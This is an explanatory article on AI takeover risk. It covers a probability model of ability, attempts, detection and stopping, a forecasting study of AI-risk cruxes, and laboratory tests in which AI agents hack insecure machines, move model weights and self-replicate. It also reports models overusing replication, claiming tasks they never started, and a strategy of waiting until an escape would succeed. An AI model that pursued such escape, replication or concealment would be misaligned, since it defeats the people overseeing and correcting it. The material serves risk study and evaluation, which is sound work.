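# Evidence that would show whether an AI able to take control is likely to do so

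## Being able to take control and being likely to

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over decisions that people now make, such as how an economy runs or when a state uses force. Philosophers and computer scientists who debate it often mix the question of whether an AI system could take control if it tried with the question of how likely one is to do so. Someone can believe that AI systems will be able to take control and still think a takeover is unlikely.

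An AI's ability to take control does not show that it is likely to do so, just as a locksmith's ability to open most of the front doors on a street does not show that the locksmith will burgle the houses. The neighbours would want to know whether the locksmith wants to steal, whether the houses have alarms, and whether anybody comes when an alarm rings. The comparison fails in one respect, because people know from long experience that few locksmiths turn to burglary, while nobody has a comparable record for AI systems far more capable than humans.

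An AI system has the *ability to dominate* when it could take lasting control from humans if it tried and nobody stopped it. Its *likelihood of dominating* is the chance that it ends up in control in the real world, given its aims, the defences against it and human choices. The systems discussed here are mostly *agents*, AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's *propensity* to do something is how often it does it when it is able to and has the chance.

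Some political philosophers count a person as dominated as soon as someone else has unaccountable power over them, even if that power is never used. The philosopher Adam Bales discusses this usage in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* but focuses on power that AI systems actually exercise. Bales also distinguishes illegitimate control over people from two other losses: the loss of the capacity to build a decent life, and the loss of humanity's influence over where civilisation goes. Bales concludes that the most radical of these losses would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such power is still speculative.

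### Two positions

Many people who expect an AI takeover base that expectation on the size of the AI's advantage. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Such an advantage depends on the opposition, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be of little use today. Dominating the world may be harder than destroying it, because a ruler also has to be safe from later attacks.

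Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone, without superhuman intelligence. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. He supposed that an AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, and estimated that its maker could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. Unplugging them would not be simple, because they could recruit human allies or hide on company servers that appeared to be doing honest work.

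Karnofsky argues that AI systems could end civilisation if they tried, and sets aside whether they would want to. Karnofsky finds this alarming enough on its own, because very few things have that ability, and thinks the burden of proof is on whoever believes a new one is safe.

To conclude that an AI able to take control is likely to do so, we need some reason to expect it to try. The usual reason is that power, like money, helps with almost any goal, so a system pursuing goals would tend to seek it. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, adds the strong premise that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will succeed. This rules out a successful defence, unless "capable" already means capable of beating every defence. Bales doubts the step from pursuing goals to seeking power, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably,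 partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

After 1945 the United States alone had nuclear weapons, but it did not turn that lead into lasting rule. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how a post-war American plan collapsed once Stalin saw that the West could outvote the Soviet Union, and the Cold War followed. Bostrom answers that much of what holds humans back may not hold back a machine. For instance, people hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an artificial system might not.

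Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI's power does not have to rise with its capabilities, which they accept will probably keep rising indefinitely. They describe a chain from capability to power and from power to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can keep a very capable system from becoming powerful, so they work on giving powerful systems acceptable aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from getting much power. In an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said that power depends partly on the environment in which people deploy a system, and "that environment is something that we control".

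Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to keep unsafe systems out of powerful roles, because organisations try a system on small jobs before they trust it with large ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Engineers can also limit each system's access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem too, and expect better AI to help catch it.

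*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that intelligence and power have always gone together, if only because powerful people hire physicists. It adds that organisations, including the American armed forces, already let AI near consequential decisions. The military example is only partly relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor expressly exclude military AI from their analysis, although that is a large omission from a case for calm. A point in their own *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) is more awkward for their argument. They note that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which happens slowly. They mean human attackers, but an AI agent that broke into a system would not have to wait either, and only the defences would then offer protection.

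### Four factors

Breaking the likelihood into factors makes it easier to see where these people disagree:

- **A** is the chance that the system is able to dominate.
- **T** is the chance that it tries, given that it is able. Trying means acting so as to gain control, and implies nothing about feelings.
- **D** is the chance that people detect the attempt in time.
- **S** is the chance that they stop it, given that they have detected it.

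If an undetected attempt always succeeds, people defeat an attempt with probability D × S. The likelihood of dominating by way of a single attempt is then

A × T × (1 − D × S).

If A = 0.8, T = 0.3 and D = S = 0.9, people defeat 81% of attempts and 19% succeed, so the result is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.19, or about 4.6%. If D alone falls to 0.5, people defeat only 45% of attempts and the result rises to about 13%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the four quantities.

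The arithmetic still helps to compare the two positions. Dung's premise amounts to setting D × S at zero, which makes the result in the example 24%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions can keep A low by limiting access, and can keep D and S high. The two sides could agree completely about what a model can do in a laboratory and still get very different products.

A, D and S also affect one another. D must be the chance of catching a system that can dominate and is trying to, and such a system would hide better than the clumsy ones people catch now. Defenders will also have better tools by then, including AI. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives weight to both in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The success of a bid for power depends on the system's capability and the opposition it meets, and Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to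 getting it "non-trivial". For example, a system might need factories or laboratories, which are hard to hide.

Carlsmith's estimate is the best-known use of this method. It multiplies six conditional probabilities, from whether developers can build strategically capable AI by 2070 to whether losing control to it would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects. The product was about 5% in 2021, and Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% a year later. The evaluation organisation METR sorts evidence similarly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under means, motive and opportunity. Means correspond roughly to A, motive to T, and opportunity to the gaps that D and S leave. METR applies these categories to a smaller event than a takeover, a *rogue deployment*, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or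 permission.

### More than one attempt

It is unrealistic to consider only a single attempt, because companies run very many copies of a model and new models keep arriving. If each attempt by a system able to take control has a 19% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. To keep the risk from ten attempts under 10%, defenders would need about a 99% chance of stopping each one. If stopping an attempt requires both detection and response, each would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

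Real attempts would not be independent, though, and an earlier attempt could raise or lower the chance that a later one succeeds. Defenders learn from failed attempts. Carlsmith expects a serious incident to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and points out that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. If people learn quickly, the tenth attempt would face much stronger defences than the first.

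Copies of one model also share strengths and flaws. If all ten attempts use the same trick against the same alarm, they may all work or all fail. In that extreme case, the risk from ten attempts is 19%, the same as from one.

The third kind of dependence is the most worrying, because it weakens the evidence. A capable system has reason not to make an attempt it expects to fail. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a real chance of winning together. Carlsmith likewise thinks a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after release, as long as the risk of detection outweighed the gain. The attempts that people see and defeat would then come mainly from weaker or more careless systems. A good record of defeating those attempts would be rather weak evidence about D for a system that had waited.

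### Control without an attempt

AI systems could also end up in control without trying to take it, if people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens than one funded by the citizens' own taxes.

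Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments moves faster than one that checks every choice, so the careful firm loses business. Companies that grow rich this way can lobby against rules that would slow them down. People might stay prosperous and still lose their say over what the economy is for. In a harsher scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

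The thing to watch on this route is the *veto point*, a place in a process where a human can in practice stop or reverse what an AI system is doing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the problem when they write that, if a person must approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or a less safe competitor wins. They trust audits and monitoring instead.

Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that the handover story contains plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them, and that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička borrows an image from the history of warfare: technology opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. This is a fair objection to treating the handover as automatic. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they answer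 that the economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another. Resistance would also have to come while the veto points still worked.

If P is the risk from attempts and H is the chance of such a handover given that no attempt has succeeded, the total risk is P + (1 − P) × H. With P at 4.6% and H at 5%, again only for illustration, the total is about 9.3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates its total the same way, multiplying along each branch and then adding the branches that end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. The two routes also reinforce each other, because an agent that already manages a company's money and servers would need to steal less in an attempt.

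### What people can observe

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probability estimates of this kind. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI acting against its developer's or user's intent, with disastrous results) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. That is a reason to look for evidence, and four observable things are relevant to the factors.

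| Observable matter | Factors | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI acquires resources on its own | A, and T if nobody asked it to | Money, computing power and extra copies are means of control |
| Whether AI persuades people at scale | A and S | Human allies can do what software cannot, and may refuse to switch it off |
| Whether people notice misbehaviour and answer it in time | D and S | The frequency of misbehaviour also bears on T |
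| Whether people can still say no as they come to depend on AI | S and H | A shutdown that nobody can afford stops nothing |

*Misbehaviour* here means that an AI system knowingly acts against the instructions or evident wishes of the people it works for, so honest mistakes do not count. Most detection is done by a *monitor*, a person or program, often another AI model, that reviews what an agent does and raises an alert. Many monitors read the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. An *open-weight model* is the hardest kind of system to stop because anyone can download and run its files, so its maker cannot recall it.

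T is the hardest factor to learn about. Researchers can test a model's propensity by giving it a chance to misbehave, but many models recognise that they are probably being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Their good behaviour in tests may therefore not carry over to real work.

An observation matters most when it answers a *crux*, an observable question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger one. Forecasters measure a crux by how much the answer would change that person's probability. Narayanan and Kapoor offered one when they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it does, A is higher than they suppose, and S is probably lower.

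## The forecasting experiment that looked for evidence both sides would accept

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look together for cruxes, questions whose answers would shift their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a later version in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates". In this method, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration, opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

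The institute had held a larger tournament in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Some readers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before. The 2023 experiment gave a smaller group much more time to consider them.

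### Eight weeks of discussion

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31.

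Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and tried to think of cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for a ten-minute forecast, and four into questions that participants studied for about an hour.

All the cruxes concerned the larger question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of those six credited how governments and the public had reacted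 to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. In a closing survey, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. The sceptics also expected very capable AI, despite their low risk estimates. They gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Some sceptics argued that an AI would also need physical abilities, which would come later, and that a long tail of important tasks would still require people.

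The question defines catastrophe more narrowly than loss of control to AI, so an AI that ruled over a living, prosperous humanity would not count. One concerned participant cut their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive, which they thought about 10% likely. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that focusing on it might be misleading.

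The groups were closer on a broader set of bad outcomes, which also included a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group put the probability of at least one of these before 2100 at 35%, and the sceptics put it at 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. The question closest to domination was when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics, though some participants did not think this would necessarily be bad.

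### How to score a crux

A good crux has a reasonable chance of going either way and would change someone's forecast a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in a measure called *value of information*. Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes" to the crux. Then

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U)),

where P(U|C) is the forecast after a yes, and

KL(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

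The last expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and a is right, the divergence equals the improvement they can expect in their score from moving from b to a. The logarithms are to base 10. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many participants moved between very low forecasts, and the researchers think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The formula still gives the second change about nine times as much weight as the first, compared with thirty times for a plain difference in percentage points.

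Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrations. A concerned forecaster at 25% finds a crux with a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower their forecast to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% finds another crux with a 20% chance of a yes, which would raise their forecast to 3.37%, while a no would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their chances, each pair averages back to the starting forecast:

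- concerned: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%
- sceptic: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%

A forecaster's current forecast should equal the average of their forecasts after a yes and after a no, weighted by the chance of each answer. A forecaster who expected to be higher on average after hearing the answer should raise the forecast now. The organisers asked only for the chance of a yes and the forecast after a yes, and used this rule to work out the forecast after a no. *CruxBench* (2026), which measures how well AI models think up cruxes, relies on the same rule because its data come from a forecasting platform, where researchers see only how forecasts moved after the actual answer.

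The formula gives the concerned forecaster's crux a value of about 0.0127 and the sceptic's 0.0023. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe occurs would be worth 0.244 to the concerned forecaster and 0.024 to the sceptic, who has less to learn because someone at 1% is already fairly sure what will happen. The cruxes are therefore worth about 5% and 9.5% as much as an oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these examples to match the experiment, in which the best question for the median person in each group reached 5.29% and 9.53%.

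A second measure, *value of discrimination*, shows whether an answer would bring two people together:

VOD = D now − [p × D after a yes + (1 − p) × D after a no].

D is the disagreement between the two forecasts a and b, calculated as KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a). The two people usually also disagree about the chance of a yes, so p combines their estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. They can expect to disagree less once they know the answer if VOD is positive, and more if it is negative.

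### The best shared crux

The question that did best on the second measure was about METR, then called ARC Evals. It asked whether, by 31 December 2030, ARC Evals "or a project with similar objectives" would "conclude that state-of-the-art AI models have the ability to" do three things:

1. "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication";
2. "effectively acquire resources";
3. "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

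The evaluator has to show these abilities in the real world or in closely similar tests, and decides for itself what counts as effective. The first condition requires only plans that a model could carry out to copy itself without direct human help. The third is less clear. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary noted that, on one reading, a frontier model built for specialised hardware would have to do work that takes a team of human engineers. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

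Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gave 121 pairs. One of two versions of this question was the best available crux for 49 pairs, and the runner-up was best for only seven. Even so, answering it would close only about 5% of the gap.

The median pair, Blake and Yael (both aliases), shows why. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.20%, gave a 15% chance of a yes, and would move to 0.22% after a yes or 0.196% after a no. Yael, from the concerned group, started at 22.9%, gave a 31.5% chance of a yes, and would move to 30.5% after a yes or 19.4% after a no. The compromise chance of a yes is 22.17%.

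The pair start 22.7 percentage points apart. They would be about 30 points apart after a yes and 19.2 after a no. On the logarithmic measure, D is 0.4928 now and would be 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The weighted average of those two outcomes is 0.4665, a fall of 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same percentage to the gap, which reduces it to 21.48 points. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps gives about 21.7. By either method, the expected gap is roughly one point smaller.

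Most of that comes from the possibility that years pass and no evaluator finds these abilities, which would make the concerned slightly less worried. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance, so this change adds little to the average. Sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to later being above 1% without contradicting themselves, because those cases alone would bring the average of their possible later estimates above 0.1%.

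The 5% is therefore a forecast made before anyone knew the answer, and does not measure how much people should change their minds once they know it. When Rosenberg and colleagues combined the sceptics' planned reactions with the concerned group's much higher probability of a yes, the METR question became about 120 times as valuable for the median sceptic.

It is also a question about ability. James, a sceptic, pointed out that a model might only just pass, and could do so without operating freely in the world or harming anyone. He added that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Of the four factors, a yes would be evidence about A and could even raise D and S. For similar reasons, some of the concerned were unsure whether a yes should raise or lower their forecasts. One added ten points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, while another would worry slightly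 less because evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030.

### Why the two sides wanted different evidence

Most other cruxes mattered to one group and hardly at all to the other. The table gives each group's median chance of a yes, and its median forecast of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. The medians in a row can come from different people, so averaging the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer, does not exactly reproduce the group's overall median forecast.

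| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
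| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether researchers could solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems acceptable aims. An agreed theoretical solution would have lowered their median forecast to 2%, but would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast. The sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments and to think that killing everyone is very hard. They cared more about whether lethal technology was advancing and whether an AI had sought power, for instance by swinging an election without anyone asking it to.

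Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. American economic growth of 4% a year would not have changed the median forecast in either group, and neither would a law requiring companies to test AI before release.

For each group, the most valuable question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Some of this may be deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers' views as evidence. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their views a lot by 2030, they have probably seen something important. Participants had little of this trust in the other group. Gus, a sceptic, said the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and saw little reason to follow them.

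The question about alignment researchers would therefore be expected to increase disagreement between the groups. Riley, who was concerned, would lower a 30% forecast to 15% if those researchers became much less worried, and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic whose forecast was 0.0000001%, would not change it. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become much less worried, so their expected disagreement grows by about 10%. Peer cruxes also omit the most useful information, which is the evidence that would change the peers' minds.

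With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking could be due to chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, the top questions ranked fairly consistently, but the order of most of the sceptics' other cruxes was largely random.

### The METR question and the forecasts since 2023

The METR question cannot resolve as a no before the end of 2030, but a yes could come at any time. The abstract of the 2025 journal article, on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, still treats the cruxes as unresolved. A yes requires an evaluator to reach all three conclusions. Laboratory tests of self-replication bear mainly on the first. METR's 2026 findings on rogue deployments concern agents inside AI companies, whereas the third conclusion is about evading shutdown in the wild.

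Forecasts of AI progress have been easier to check. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had greatly underestimated that progress. The superforecasters gave only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that later occurred. They expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025, each scoring 35 of 42 points.

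Neither group's forecasts of an AI catastrophe depended much on progress in mathematics. The mathematics question in the table asked whether AI would find the key to the Collatz conjecture or to one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics gave this twice the chance that the concerned did. By the groups' own forecasts, a yes should barely change the sceptics' estimate of the risk and should make the concerned slightly less worried.

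Rosenberg and colleagues do not settle how much a good forecasting record up to 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100. The underestimates of AI progress count most against sceptics who relied on slow progress, such as James, who thought human-level AI "much harder than experts think", because faster progress leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. Sceptics who rely on the difficulty of killing everyone, or on society responding well to early harm, have less reason to change their forecasts. They would learn more from seeing how people handle an AI system that misbehaves.

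## Laboratory tests of self-replication

An AI company can switch off a model that runs only on the company's own computers. If the model had copied itself onto machines elsewhere, and could pay for or steal more, people would have to find and remove every copy. The METR question was about this ability, and researchers have tested parts of it in laboratories since at least 2023. Most of these tests measure only whether a model can copy itself when told to.

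### What an AI would need to keep itself running

Copying a model means copying its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine what it produces, and then starting the software that runs them. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, wrote 201 tasks for the UK's AI Security Institute, covering four things an agent would need to do without its maker:

- obtain resources, meaning money or computing power;
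- obtain its own weights from wherever its maker keeps them;
- replicate onto other computers, so that a working copy runs there;
- persist, by keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for a long time.

With an open-weight model, the second step is easy. An agent might also meet the first need lawfully, by earning money from a business.

No model could complete every step of self-replication in 2025. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* reports that models were good at using cloud companies' websites and sending cryptocurrency, and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching fake identity card, and some drew the card as a few crude shapes. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get model weights past more realistic security. The institute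 expected better image generators to help with the identity check soon, so these failures are weak evidence of what models released since then can do.

The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time on a single task has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰). But the scores may also understate what the models could do, because some reported finishing tasks they had never started, or noticed that the setting was simulated and then refused to continue.

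The institute designed the tests mainly to show when an agent cannot replicate. If an agent cannot do one of the necessary steps, it probably cannot replicate in the real world, but passing every step separately does not show that it can do them all in sequence. For example, an agent with an independent 80% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 41% of the time.

### Tests of the whole sequence

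In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI agents could copy themselves from start to finish. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded, but the agents already had access to the machine that would hold the copy, so they did not have to break in. The paper disputes earlier assessments by OpenAI and Google DeepMind that had found minimal risk.

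In May 2026 the safety group Palisade Research added a break-in to this kind of test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to take over a deliberately insecure computer and install a working AI model on it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

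These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. If refusals are counted as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72% of runs, and GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time, succeeded in about 15%.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Took over the computer | Moved the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
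| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

The rise from 6% to 81% came from later models getting better at moving a very large file and getting the software to run at the other end. This is ordinary work for a system administrator, but a replicating AI would need to do it too. Better hacking explains none of the rise, because Opus 4 already took over the computer every time, which mostly shows how weak the target was.

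The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that the researchers had placed within reach. They did not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their makers' servers. Smaller open-weight models copied their own weights, and one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of runs on a single data-centre chip. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave this model one instruction on a machine in Canada. It spread to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy starting the next attack, before the researchers ended the experiment.

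Air and colleagues repeated the steps many times with the larger Qwen3.5, which succeeded in 19% of runs on the first computer, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, an agent with one try at each computer would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts, though a real agent could try again.

### What the tests left out

Air and colleagues list many of the limits of their tests. Each target had a single, fairly simple weakness and none of the defences that companies normally add, such as software that detects intruders. Each also held login details that real websites rarely expose. The instructions named the target, so the agent did not have to search the internet for one. The target also already had the expensive chips that a large model needs.

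Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought this was probably the first time an AI model had broken into a server to copy itself there, but pointed out that malicious software has copied itself for decades. Moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new victim would also be easy to notice.

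Frontier models are much larger than the Qwen3.5 model, which has 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and takes up about 119 gigabytes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion. A 5-trillion-parameter model stored the same way would take up about 4,900 gigabytes and could run only in a data centre. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that for this reason self-replication is not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

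Air and colleagues reply that organisations working with AI routinely move large files, and that a capable agent could install a smaller model. The second reply only partly answers the objection, because the smaller model could do less than the agent that installed it. The size objection is strongest against escape onto ordinary computers and much weaker against a rogue deployment inside an AI company, where the weights and suitable machines are already in the same place.

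### Later results from 2026

Two later experiments used models small enough to avoid part of the size problem. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and used an open-weight model to plan its attacks. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. After seven days it had spread to an average of 20.4 machines per run, and some copies were seven generations removed from the first. This is better evidence of sustained spread than Palisade's chain of three, since the machines varied and the worm ran for a week. But the researchers built the worm to spread and had put the weaknesses on the machines.

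*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model, slowly, across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Nolan reports that in a separate test on eight simulated devices, the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, while smaller models could do individual steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

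Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux software project, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics also complained that the model in control ran on a different computer from the devices it was spreading to. If so, the experiments showed separately that a model can run on cheap devices and that a model can spread between machines, but nobody has yet shown one model doing both.

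All these results should raise A, the chance that a system is able to dominate, for anyone who thought that AI could not copy itself at all. They provide almost no evidence about T, the chance that it tries. Air and colleagues state that they measured only capability, and they instructed every agent in their main experiments to replicate.

### Two models with the same ability

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure propensity separately. They put 21 models in charge of a simulated online service on a cluster, a group of computers that software manages together. Each model could start more copies of the service, but its instructions never mentioned copying. In the first setting, customer requests rose until the service slowed down. The model had to take "appropriate measures" to restore it, and a few extra copies would be enough.

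Each model had ten trials. Zhang and colleagues recorded the *replication rate*, the share of trials in which the agent started at least one new copy, and the *overuse rate*, the share in which it started more than the job required. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both had a replication rate of 100% and fixed the service every time. Qwen's overuse rate was 100% and Claude's was 0%. Qwen started 66 copies over the ten trials, while Claude started 20.

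The researchers combined these measures in a risk score:

risk = replication rate × (½ × overuse rate + ½ × scaled number of copies).

The last term converts the total number of copies to a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen scored 1.00 and Claude 0.05, although they would have scored the same on a test of only whether each model could copy itself.

This is the clearest small example of ability without propensity because both models had the same job, tools and opportunity, and both used the ability successfully in every trial. They differed in how much they used it once the job was done. In terms of the four factors, a test of replication alone measures something relevant to A, and two systems with equal A can still have very different T.

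The example is also limited because it had only ten trials, and a model that overused the power a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten trials. "Replication" here meant starting extra copies on computers that the operator had provided, which is a routine command, and Claude's own weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Starting too many copies may also be a mistake rather than misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models kept going because they were unsure whether they had finished. Two Qwen3 models overused the power somewhat less when they reasoned before acting.

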